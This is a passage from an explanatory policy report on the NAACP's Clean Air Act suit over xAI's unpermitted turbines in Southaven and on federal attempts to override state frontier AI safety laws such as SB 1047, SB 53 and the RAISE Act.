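These are estimates of what the plant could emit, and it would emit less if it ran only part of the time. The nearest homes are half a mile away, and an elementary school is within about a mile. Southaven residents have filed a separate class action over the noise, as the Mississippi Free Press (2026) reported.

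### Why the state required no permits

In July 2025 the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality told xAI that the turbines would be exempt. It called them mobile because each would stay on a flatbed trailer, and temporary because each would be on site for less than 12 months.

The NAACP replied in court papers that "the first purported exemption is inapplicable; the second does not exist." It cited the manufacturer's specifications for one of the models, which is 14 feet tall, almost 100 feet long and more than 200,000 pounds once installed. A machine that size is mobile mainly in the sense that it can be transported to a site and installed there. Earthjustice adds that the EPA has ruled that such turbines need permits before they can run.

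In 2026 the state also let xAI run some of the temporary turbines for another five months because their permanent replacements were late. The replacements already had air permits, so something other than air permitting was delaying the plant by then. xAI did save time at the start by not applying for permits, but it's unclear how much.

### The citizen suit

The Clean Air Act lets private parties sue a polluter in a citizen suit. They must first give the company, the state and the EPA 60 days' notice, which leaves time for the company to comply or for a regulator to act. The NAACP and its Mississippi conference waited the 60 days and sued on April 14.

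They asked the court to stop the turbines until xAI had permits, to order the best available pollution controls, and to impose penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. The penalties would go to the US Treasury, not the NAACP. On May 6 they also asked for a preliminary injunction, which would stop the turbines while the case went on.

### What the Justice Department asked for

The federal government first showed interest in the case on May 13, when Adam Gustafson, a senior Justice Department lawyer, wrote in a notice to the court that the government might take part because of its priorities on AI. He quoted the policy of sustaining "America's global AI dominance," a phrase that West Virginia's legislators had copied into their data center law.

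The full argument came on June 15, in the U.S. Department of Justice's *The United States' Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026). It runs like this:

1. The Clean Air Act lets the federal government join a citizen suit "as a matter of right at any time."
2. Someone who joins a case this way has the same rights as an original party, so the government becomes a plaintiff.
3. A plaintiff can drop a case before the defendant has answered the complaint, and xAI had not yet answered.
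4. Because the government is the main enforcer of the Act, it can drop the NAACP's claims along with its own, even if the NAACP objects.
5. If the Act didn't allow this, it might be unconstitutional, because Article II of the Constitution gives the president the power to enforce federal law and to decide when not to.

The argument that the government can drop somebody else's case is doubtful. Normally, when one plaintiff leaves a lawsuit, the others can continue it. The government also had no claims of its own to drop, since it had joined only to end the case.

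The department also gave policy reasons, citing Trump's orders on AI dominance and the energy emergency, and a June 2026 memorandum in which he complained that bureaucracy had slowed the military's adoption of AI. Governor Tate Reeves of Mississippi supported the department in a letter, warning that a shutdown would cause "an immediate and substantial disruption to the State's economy." The department's lawyers didn't mention China in their own memorandum.

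### The military's use of Grok

The main evidence on security was a declaration by Cameron Stanley, the chief digital and AI officer of the Department of War (the Defense Department's current name). He called Grok's continued operation "a matter of paramount national security." He said Grok is one of only three advanced models suitable for critical operations on Secret and Top Secret networks, and credited it with helping American forces hit 2,000 targets in 96 hours during Operation Epic Fury, part of the war with Iran.

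This is much better evidence of military use than the backers of Stratos offered in Utah, where officials named no military tenant or contract. But it supports keeping Grok available, which the military could want without wanting these turbines to run without permits. In the passages the department quoted, Stanley didn't say how much of the Southaven plant's power the military's version of Grok needs, or whether that version could run on computers elsewhere. Part of his concern was having spare computing capacity to refine and upgrade the model later.

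The NAACP asked for a shutdown only until xAI had permits. That could still take months, so the military's worry about an interruption wasn't unreasonable. A judge could address that worry by giving xAI time to install pollution controls, or by letting it run only as many turbines as the military work needs.

Laura Thoms of Earthjustice dismissed the security claim as "a desperate attempt to protect wealthy tech companies." Some suspicion is warranted, because Musk gave more to Trump's presidential campaign than any other donor (Daly and Condon, 2026, *In boost to Musk, Justice Department seeks to dismiss air pollution lawsuit*). Stanley's account of Grok may still be true, but Musk's donations are a good reason not to let the administration decide by itself, without giving a judge any reasons, which companies private citizens may sue.

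After several pages on AI and the war, the department's lawyers wrote that their reasons "do not dictate whether this Court should dismiss this case." In their view, the judge had no authority to review those reasons. On that theory, the government could also end a suit against a paint factory, and a later administration could end suits against companies it favored. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, points out that nearly every major federal environmental law has a citizen suit provision, so the theory would have affected far more than air pollution cases.

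Congress wrote a narrower security exemption into the Clean Air Act. The president can exempt a plant from the limits on hazardous pollutants for up to two years if he finds that the technology to meet them isn't available and that the exemption serves national security. In its memorandum, the department didn't rely on this exemption, which would have covered only some of the NAACP's claims.

### "Diligent prosecution"

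The Act also generally bars a citizen suit if the EPA or the state has already sued the polluter over the same violation and is "diligently prosecuting" that case. Coleman writes that the Justice Department typically relies on this rule to try to stop citizen suits. It couldn't do so here because neither the EPA nor Mississippi had sued xAI.

The department argued that the rule "reinforces, rather than divests" the government's freedom to decide that nobody should enforce the law in a particular case. *Quick Takes*, from Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program, notes that the department left this step largely unexplained. If the government could always end a citizen suit by objecting, it would have little reason to prosecute diligently.

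The department replied that requiring the government to prosecute before it can stop a private suit would be unconstitutional, because Congress can't order the president to prosecute. But the rule doesn't order anyone to prosecute. If the EPA chooses not to, the citizen suit continues.

The department had a better argument from *Gwaltney*, a 1987 Supreme Court case about the Clean Water Act. The court imagined that the EPA had ordered a polluter to comply and had agreed in return not to seek penalties. It said that letting citizens then sue for those penalties would undermine the agency's discretion to make such deals. The department argued that a suit the government opposes altogether intrudes even more. But the public benefits from the deal in *Gwaltney* because the polluter has to comply, whereas no regulator had ordered xAI to do anything in Southaven.

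### The False Claims Act comparison

The department also drew on *Polansky*, a 2023 Supreme Court case under the False Claims Act, which lets private people sue companies that defraud the government. The court held that the government, after first declining to take over such a suit, could join it later and have it dismissed. Suits under that law look similar to the Southaven suit but differ from it in ways that hurt the department's case.

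| | Clean Air Act citizen suit | False Claims Act suit |
|---|---|---|
| In whose name people sue | Their own | The government's |
| Whether they must show an injury of their own | Yes | No |
| Who receives the money | The Treasury, apart from up to $100,000 for environmental or health projects | The Treasury, with a share for the person who sued |
| How the government can stop the suit | By diligently prosecuting its own case | By dismissing it, even if that person objects |

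The government can reasonably drop a case that someone else brings on its behalf over the government's own losses, but a Southaven resident breathing exhaust has a grievance of her own. The False Claims Act also expressly lets the government dismiss cases brought under it, as the department conceded in a footnote. The department wanted the judge to read the same power into a statute that doesn't mention it.

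The department answered that the missing power is the problem. It argued that penalties are a public punishment, so private groups that can seek them over the president's objection are exercising his power. Several Supreme Court justices have raised similar doubts about citizen suits. But the court held in *Laidlaw* (2000) that penalties can also help the people who sue, by deterring further pollution. The department acknowledged that *Laidlaw* binds Judge Brown and said it would argue on appeal that the decision was wrong.

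### Judge Brown's order of October 19

The Justice Department left the EPA's administrator, Lee Zeldin, out of its June motion, which looked like a mistake. It added him in July, according to *EPA joins DOJ's legal defense of Musk's xAI* (Kanu and Wittenberg, 2026).

In August, Brown told the lawyers by telephone that she intended to deny dismissal. The government appealed on September 18, before she had issued a written ruling, arguing that her delay amounted to a denial. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, refused to pause the case, and Brown later called the appeal premature. The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026) has a timeline of the filings.

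Her written order of October 19 let the EPA administrator join the suit but not end it. She wrote that the federal government, though a primary enforcer of the Act, doesn't have "complete control over all Clean Air Act litigation." She found that Congress meant to let people sue when governments "may, for whatever reason, decline to enforce" the Act. A government can preclude a citizen suit, she wrote, by enforcing the law itself through diligent prosecution.

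The Act's history didn't help the department either. In 1990 Congress rejected an amendment that would have let the EPA administrator take over a citizen's claims for penalties and end them. Brown said this showed at most that some members of that Congress thought the administrator lacked that power.

Brown held that the national security rationale was irrelevant to the motion, according to Moltzen (2026), in *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*. Under her reading of the Act, people can sue whatever the government's reason for not enforcing the law, so it makes no difference how good the reason is. The ruling therefore did not decide whether Grok is important to the military or whether the turbines' exhaust matters more. The appeals board in the Boulder City case did weigh the government's AI priority before applying the usual standard, but Brown had no need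 to, and the department had told her not to.

### The government's claim against the NAACP

Brown had given the government until October 23 to file a formal pleading if it wanted to take part in the case. The government had joined as a plaintiff, as the NAACP was, so it filed a crossclaim that day, which is a claim against a party on the same side. It asked Brown to declare that the suit "cannot proceed against the objection of the United States" and to make the NAACP pay the government's costs.

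The crossclaim repeats Stanley's statements about Grok and the argument Brown had rejected four days earlier. It may be useful to the government mainly as a way to get a final ruling it can appeal. Until a court rules on it, the NAACP has to defend itself against the Justice Department as well as pursue its case against xAI.

### Her ruling on xAI's own motion

xAI had separately asked Brown to dismiss the suit. It argued that the turbines were exempt because they were mobile, that the NAACP had no right to sue under the Act, and that citizen suits were unconstitutional. On October 30 she rejected all of this.

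The judge ruled that the turbines are not mobile sources under the federal rules that Mississippi's air plan adopts. Stan (2026) reports in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* that the state regulator had "fairly notified" xAI of its view, but the court didn't have to follow that view. xAI's reliance on the state's letter could still count in its favor if the judge has to set a penalty.

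On the constitutional question, Brown reasoned that people who bring citizen suits act for themselves and seek penalties that remedy their own injury, so they aren't using the government's executive power (Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026) quotes the passage). This reasoning also undercuts the government's crossclaim, which depends on the opposite view.

### What remains undecided

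Brown's October 30 ruling removes xAI's main justification for having no permits, but she has not ruled that xAI broke the law, and the NAACP still has to prove its case. The crossclaim was also pending at the end of October. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, had not commented publicly on the ruling by November 1, and it was unclear whether the company would seek an appeal.

The preliminary injunction matters most to people living near the plant. Brown had scheduled a hearing on it for August 24, but more than five months after the NAACP's request she had still not ruled. The government contributed to the slow start. Its notice in May supported xAI's request for more time, and by the department's own account, Brown gave both of them until June 15 as a result. xAI's lawyer complained that the NAACP had itself waited eight months after the turbines went in to ask for an injunction.

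The security claim may well count for more at the preliminary injunction stage, because a judge has to consider the public interest and the harm to each side, as well as who is likely to win. In *Winter v. NRDC* (2008), the Supreme Court lifted limits on the Navy's use of sonar because it gave more weight to the Navy's training than to possible harm to marine mammals. The government could make a similar argument about Grok. It would then need to show what the military would lose if particular turbines stopped, which it didn't have to do when it claimed an absolute right to end the case.

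Penalties alone probably wouldn't have stopped xAI. The maximum penalty for one violation lasting a year is about $45 million. The NAACP alleges several such violations, but SpaceX was worth more than $2 trillion when it went public in June.

The turbines kept running during the litigation. In October the state still maintained that they complied with its rules. If the five-month extension covers the oldest units, they can stay until about January 2027, and by then xAI may have replaced some of them with permitted permanent turbines. In that case, neighbors could have breathed the exhaust for almost a year and a half before any court decided whether xAI was allowed to emit it.

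## Attempts to override state AI safety laws

In the Southaven case, the Justice Department tried to stop private citizens from enforcing a federal law. Since 2025 the White House and its allies in Congress have also tried to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws, including some meant to prevent disasters. So far they have mostly failed. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop a proposed ban on enforcing state AI laws, and California and New York later adopted rules for frontier models. Congressional supporters of an override now usually offer federal safety rules in exchange.

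### SB 1047

California's legislature passed SB 1047, the first major state bill on frontier models, in August 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, hire outside auditors, and keep the ability to shut a model down. Earlier that month, state Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, had made concessions by dropping the attorney general's power to sue over careless safety practices before they caused harm and replacing a planned new agency with a board.

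In a letter to Wiener opposing the bill, OpenAI (2024) said it supported a single federal framework, which would help America "maintain its competitive advantage against countries like China," according to NDTV. It also warned that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave California. If they moved to Texas, that would hurt California without helping China.

Other opponents had different concerns. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, argued in a letter to Wiener that there was little scientific evidence for the disasters the bill was meant to prevent (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). Crowell & Moring's *Gov. Newsom Vetoes AI Bill but Leaves the Door Open*, a law firm's summary, lists Meta and Nancy Pelosi among those who thought the bill would hinder innovation, and Elon Musk and Anthropic among its supporters. Anthropic, however, had said only that the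 bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), he points out that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, but he doesn't mention China. The only race he mentions is the "race to regulate" a young technology. His main complaint is that the bill covered only the largest models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also disagrees with the view, close to OpenAI's, that California has no role in regulating AI's effects on national security.

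Michigan Public (2024) mentioned Silicon Valley's competition "in the global AI race" when it reported Newsom's veto, but that was the reporter's context and not Newsom's reason. He did worry about curbing innovation, and earlier that month he had said publicly that the bill might have a chilling effect on open-source developers. California has 32 leading AI companies, which is enough reason for its governor to worry about innovation even without foreign competition.

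### The "Winning the AI Race" hearing

On May 8, 2025, the Senate Commerce Committee, chaired by Ted Cruz, heard from executives Sam Altman of OpenAI, Lisa Su of the chip designer AMD, Michael Intrator of the data center company CoreWeave, and Brad Smith of Microsoft. Cruz had said in the committee's announcement, *Chairman Cruz Announces Full Committee Hearing on May 8th*, that the hearing would help find ways to remove restraints on the AI supply chain.

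*Transcript* (Lima-Strong, 2025) reproduces the whole hearing, which makes it unusually good for testing how people use the argument. Senators and witnesses said "China" 39 times. The table sorts those mentions by what the speaker was discussing, though a few could fit more than one row.

| Subject | Mentions of "China" |
|---|---|
| Selling American AI abroad and controlling chip exports | 11 |
| Who is ahead, and why winning matters | 11 |
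| Whether to regulate AI developers | 6 |
| DeepSeek and other Chinese AI companies | 5 |
| Energy | 4 |
| American investment in Chinese companies | 2 |

Two Republican senators made all six mentions in the row on regulation. Cruz made four in his opening statement, where he said America had to choose between entrepreneurial freedom and the "command and control policies of Europe." Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming made the other two. She said the lead over China had shrunk to about six months, and asked Altman how a "patchwork" of state rules would affect competitiveness.

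Altman replied that it would be "quite bad" and that he found it hard to imagine complying with 50 sets of rules. He never said "China" at the hearing. When asked who was winning, he said that American models were the best in the world but not far ahead, and that the country needed "sensible regulation that does not slow us down." Two years earlier, he had proposed a federal agency to license and audit powerful models (Fortune, 2025).

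Su said America led but that its leadership was "absolutely not guaranteed," and she asked mainly for computing capacity, talent and simple export rules. Intrator called China the country's largest competitor. He wanted consistent rules everywhere because a company could build an expensive data center in a state and then find that local regulations kept it from using the center fully. Smith said the winner would be the country whose technology the rest of the world adopted. He opposed requiring companies to get government approval before releasing a model, "including at state levels."

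Smith also said Microsoft could typically get its state and local permits for a data center in six to nine months, while a federal wetlands permit took 18 to 24 months. Those figures don't fit the usual complaint about local obstruction.

Cruz used SB 1047 as his example of European-style approval. He said it had been "overwhelmingly defeated" and would have created something like a California DMV for AI models. In fact, the legislature passed it and the governor vetoed it, and it would not have required the state to approve a model before release. Altman told Cruz that an approval regime would be "disastrous," but SB 1047 didn't contain one. Altman later told another senator that outside testing was a critical part of OpenAI's own process.

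Several Democrats agreed that the United States was in a race with China but drew different conclusions from it. Senator Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, also wanted to "win against China," and thought federal technical standards would help companies move faster. Three of the four witnesses agreed that the country needed the National Institute of Standards and Technology to set them, and the fourth, Altman, said it could be helpful. Brian Schatz of Hawaii said nobody on the committee was proposing European-style approval, and that Americans needed to understand "what we're racing for." Ed Markey of Massachusetts talked about biased algorithms that decide who gets a mortgage or a job, which harm Americans regardless of which country is ahead.

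In response, Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, treated the rivalry with the Chinese Communist Party as a reason to have rules. He asked whether other countries would write their own standards if America had none. Smith answered that "you cannot be in the game if you do nothing." He said Europe had already set the standard on privacy, because Congress never passed a national law and most large American companies now follow Europe's at home.

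At the end of the hearing, Cruz asked whether the witnesses would support a ten-year "learning period" during which states couldn't issue comprehensive AI regulation, or some other form of preemption. Altman said he wasn't sure what a learning period meant, but he liked the idea of one light federal approach. The other three also favored federal leadership. None of them asked Congress to override state laws without replacing them.

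### The ten-year ban

Within a week, House Republicans had proposed roughly that. They added a section to the budget bill, H.R. 1, to bar states and local governments for ten years from enforcing almost any law regulating AI models or automated decisions. The section contained no federal safety rules. It exempted laws that applied to everyone, such as ordinary fraud statutes, and laws that made AI easier to deploy.

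Cruz had already cited a precedent for this at the hearing, saying that in 1998 Congress banned internet taxes for ten years. The original ban applied only to certain taxes and lasted three years, although Congress kept renewing it. A ten-year ban on enforcing safety laws was a much bigger step.

As Abiri notes, the ban's supporters warned that America would otherwise lose the AI arms race to China. The House passed the bill containing the ban by one vote on May 22, but that is poor evidence that the argument persuaded anyone, because most members were deciding about taxes and Medicaid. Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia said afterward that she hadn't known about the AI section and would have voted against the bill if she had.

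Senate rules require each provision of a budget bill to affect federal spending or revenue, so Cruz rewrote the ban as a condition on federal broadband money. States that wanted the money would have to stop enforcing their AI laws. In late June he and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, agreed to cut the ban to five years and exempt laws on child safety and on the use of artists' voices and likenesses. But these laws were exempt only if they didn't put an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI, and critics thought companies would use this phrase to challenge most of them.

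Blackburn abandoned the deal within about a day. She said that Congress shouldn't block the states until it had passed its own laws on children's online safety and privacy. The Senate voted 99 to 1 early on July 1 to adopt her amendment removing the ban, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina against.

The margin was larger than the actual opposition to the ban, because Cruz himself voted to remove it once he knew he had lost, and other supporters probably did the same. He then listed those he said had hated the ban, including China, Newsom, a teachers' union leader and "radical left-wing groups." Seventeen Republican governors and 40 attorneys general from both parties had also asked Congress to drop it.

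### Why the opposition held together

Republican governors who agreed with Trump about winning the AI race against China still objected to losing their authority, and said Washington should not cancel laws their legislatures had passed. Arkansas's Sarah Huckabee Sanders, who led their letter, had been Trump's press secretary. Blackburn had a specific law to defend, because Tennessee already protected musicians from AI imitations.

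Child safety also helped the ban's opponents because parents were already worried about chatbots and it is hard to explain how a law protecting children from them would help China. The ban's drafters tried to exempt such laws but attached a condition that drove Blackburn away. They could have answered the objection with an unconditional exemption.

The third reply was that Congress had no federal standard to replace the state laws. This reply mattered most for frontier models, because people worried about catastrophic risks had less support among Republicans than parents did. It also weakened the ban's best slogan, since a senator who wanted "one national rule" could see that H.R. 1 didn't contain one.

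People can make any of these replies and still accept that America is in a race and that the race matters. That allowed Blackburn, Markey and seventeen Republican governors to take the same side.

### The defense bill and the December order

In fall 2025, Republican leaders tried again to override state AI laws, this time through the annual defense bill. Trump called for the override in November, writing on social media that without a single federal standard "China will easily catch us in the AI race." Negotiators left the provision out of the bill in early December. Senate Majority Leader John Thune called it "controversial" and said that both sides were "kind of dug in," according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*.

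Trump then signed an executive order on December 11. In it he says that the country is in a "race with adversaries for supremacy" and that excessive state regulation stands in the way of winning. A president can't cancel a state law by order, so he gave federal agencies several ways to put pressure on states:

- The Justice Department was to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws.
- The Commerce Department was to publish a list of state laws it considered too burdensome.
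- States with such laws could lose leftover money from a $42 billion broadband program, and agencies could attach similar conditions to other grants.
- The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national disclosure standard that would replace conflicting state ones.
- The Federal Trade Commission was to explain when a state law that makes a company alter a model's truthful answers would conflict with the federal ban on deception.

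Most of these attempts have a weak legal basis against frontier safety laws. To win a preemption case, the task force needs a federal statute that conflicts with the state law, and Congress hasn't passed one on frontier models. It could argue instead that the state law burdens interstate commerce, but the Supreme Court made that argument harder to win in 2023, when it upheld California's rules for pork from other states. The deception theory is aimed at laws on biased outputs, such as Colorado's, and has little bearing on a law that makes a company publish its safety plan. The threat to broadband money is more likely to work, because a governor may prefer weakening a bill to arguing in court over whether the funding condition is lawful.

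Trump also asked his advisers to draft a law for Congress. It was to leave alone state data center rules, child safety laws, and states' own use of AI. The child safety exemption may have been a response to objections raised the previous summer.

### What California and New York passed

Exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed a successor, SB 53, also by Wiener. Its main requirements apply to companies that train frontier models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, publish a report when they release a new model, and tell the state about serious safety incidents. The law also protects employees who warn about catastrophic risks, which it defines as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

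New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, about a week after Trump's order, on the condition that lawmakers amend it.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as first passed | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
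| Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Largest penalty for a violation | 30% of the cost of the computing used for training | $1 million | $30 million | $3 million |

The ban on unreasonably dangerous releases is the biggest loss. Under the amended RAISE Act and SB 53, a company must say what it will do about catastrophic risks and can be penalized if it doesn't do it. But neither law sets a level of danger at which a company must keep a model off the market. The fines are also small relative to revenue. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue for any company subject to SB 53's main duties.

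Wiener also dropped a requirement for outside audits from SB 53 before the final vote. But he had designed the bill around the advice of experts Newsom appointed after vetoing SB 1047, and they had emphasized transparency. Some of the difference between the two bills therefore reflects a change of approach rather than a last-minute concession.

Opponents used the race argument in both states. In August 2025 OpenAI urged Newsom to count companies as complying with California's rules if they had already made similar commitments to the federal government or under Europe's code of practice. It drew a comparison to the Space Race, which it suggested would have been harder to win if California had regulated its aerospace companies separately. Newsom signed SB 53 anyway, but the law lets the state accept some federal reporting rules in place of its own, which was a small part of what OpenAI wanted.

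Ordinary lobbying explains the changes in New York better than fear of China does. Hochul first proposed replacing much of the RAISE Act with California's text, and the final version stayed close to that text. She said the two states were creating a common benchmark while the federal government lagged behind. Matching California addressed the industry's complaint about conflicting state rules and also gave companies a weaker law. If fear of China had been the main reason, Hochul would more likely have vetoed the bill, or at least cited China when she signed it.

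### Political spending

Leading the Future, a political committee that started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments, also used the race argument. Its main backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It first targeted Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Its leaders said state laws like his would "open the door for China to win the global race for AI leadership."

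Donors and officials hear the China argument more often than voters do. Advertisements against Bores, for example, put less emphasis on China and attacked his past work for Palantir, a data company that sells software to immigration authorities. Their funders presumably thought Democratic primary voters in Manhattan would care more about immigration raids than about how quickly OpenAI could release a model.

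Supporters of state AI laws also have money, so the laws' survival is not simply a case of voters defeating corporate money. *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* cites a Forbes profile of a $150 million lobbying war, in which the group Americans for Responsible Innovation uses donations from people worried about AI safety to support state laws. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that backs candidates who favor AI safeguards.

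### The federal bills of 2026

In March 2026 the White House published its recommendations for a national AI law. According to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*, the White House said states should not regulate AI development because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security. States would keep their zoning power over AI infrastructure and their laws on fraud, child protection and consumer protection.

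Overriding state AI safety laws while leaving local zoning alone is odd if the purpose is to beat China. A zoning board can stop a data center, while SB 53 mostly makes a company publish documents and report incidents. The division makes more sense as politics, because Republican voters and governors care about local zoning, and the companies that most dislike frontier safety laws are few and well connected.

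On June 4, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the draft would bar states from enforcing laws on AI development for three years and, in return, impose federal requirements on the largest developers, including audits twice a year. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that the draft could displace three state laws on frontier developers. The draft would also make CAISI, the government's AI testing center, permanent by law. Illinois had passed a frontier safety bill shortly before the draft's release, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

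The draft improved on the 2025 ban, but it satisfied few people. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that House Democrats rejected it within hours and that unions and consumer groups opposed it. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* found opposition in the industry as well. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, called it the best attempt so far at a federal framework for frontier AI but said Congress shouldn't pass it as written. The institute wanted the draft to override fewer state laws and give the federal government stronger powers.

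In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which became the main AI safety bill in Congress. In September, Senate negotiators were working on their own draft. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft would give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, while overriding state AI laws. A power to block models goes further than anything in SB 53 or the RAISE Act, and it is close to the government approval that Cruz and Altman had warned about at the hearing sixteen months earlier.

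### Anthropic's draft

On October 16, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the bill's terms. The Commerce Department could block a model only by persuading a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model escaping its developer's control. No other agency could suspend a model.

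Outside evaluators would register with the department and check the companies' models. Companies could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result, and the evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk. The draft would override state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. It would not override child safety or civil rights laws.

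The damage thresholds in Anthropic's draft resemble those in California's SB 53, which uses them to define the risks a company has to plan for and report on. Under Anthropic's draft, before the government could stop a release, it would have to prove both that the harm would reach a threshold and that it is imminent. That could be very hard to show for a model nobody has released yet.

In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) argued that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is today. He also objected that evaluators could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expected evaluators to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said the draft made him "viscerally angry."

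TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) quotes an Anthropic spokesperson defending the draft as "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on." The company then told lawmakers that the draft's wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite that part. Anthropic had endorsed SB 53 the year before, so critics asked why it would now give up the state law's protections for a federal law with such a narrow power to intervene. The reported dispute was about that trade-off and had little to do with China.

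### The case for one national rule

The best argument for a national rule is that a frontier model is the same product everywhere. A company can't easily train one model for California and another for Ohio, so a strict law in one large state may in effect govern the whole country, including people who had no vote on it. The federal government also knows more than any state about biological weapons, cyberattacks and foreign spies, and much of what it knows is classified. If a model had to be stopped, a federal order would work much better than a state one. These arguments would hold even if China had no AI industry.

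The claim that state laws slow AI companies down is harder to support. At the hearing Altman said that Europeans get some new OpenAI products months late because of a long process before release. But California and New York don't require approval before release. Most large developers had already published safety plans before SB 53 required them to, and none of the four witnesses estimated how much delay a state law would cause. The fear of 50 conflicting rulebooks also doesn't apply well to frontier safety laws, since DLA Piper counted only three in June 2026 and New York had modeled much of its law on California's. The fear is more reasonable for the many state bills on hiring, deepfakes and chatbots, where a small company might have to follow several different rules.

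If a national rule is better because the federal government has more expertise and power than the states, Congress should use both when it overrides state laws. The 2025 ban used neither. The Senate draft of September 2026 would do much more, and a supporter of SB 53 could reasonably accept it in place of the state law, depending on how the duty of care and the power to block models worked in practice. Until Congress passes something like it, an override would remove the disclosure and reporting duties that states have enacted, and no federal law would require companies to keep disclosing and reporting.

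## Calls to slow AI development and the reply that China would win

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act make companies plan for catastrophic risks, but a company can obey both laws without slowing down. During 2026 more people asked for AI development itself to slow or stop, including a senator, a group of nonprofits and the heads of two leading AI companies. The usual reply was that China would win. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Trump's short version: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

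The full reply has four steps:

1. China will not slow down, whatever America does.
2. A lead in AI matters decisively.
3. If America slows down, China takes the lead.
4. A Chinese lead would be worse than the danger that slowing down would avoid.

All four assumptions have to hold for the reply to work. If China would slow down too, the countries could do it together. If a lead isn't decisive, or the slowdown is too short to lose it, waiting does little harm. And if the danger is worse than a Chinese lead, America should slow down even if it loses. The reply suits these proposals better than a zoning dispute, because a national slowdown affects every American site and a developer can't avoid it by building in another state.

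### Would China slow down?

The United States and China set up an AI dialogue in 2026, but "without a commitment to slow AI development," according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). Such a commitment would also be hard to verify, since inspectors can count missiles more easily than they can measure an AI program. Rendall and colleagues, who favor cooperation, concede that countries might not accept the monitoring an agreement would need. They also expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, on widely available hardware.

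Chinese policy documents and speeches mix ambition with caution. In 2017 the government set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 is mostly about spreading the use of AI across the economy, and aims for more than 90 percent uptake of AI devices and agents by 2030. Xi Jinping told the Politburo in April 2025 that AI brought unprecedented risks as well as opportunities, and he called for self-reliance in the technology. On his visit to Washington in September 2026 he said that AI must develop under human control. *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) reports that Trump, by contrast, has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity.

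According to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), that visit produced the dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for the two countries to tell each other about AI incidents. The White House's version, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), is nearly identical but calls the technology "super intelligence," Trump's preferred name. In November the two presidents agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in major military decisions. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the agreement in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

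Neither government appears to have asked the other to slow down, so the claim that China won't is a prediction about how it would respond to an offer America apparently hasn't made. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump said in September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. The prediction about China may be right. After Shenzhen, Bessent said American labs had to keep their lead as the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks, and a Chinese official could say the same about American models.

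### Is the race a fiction?

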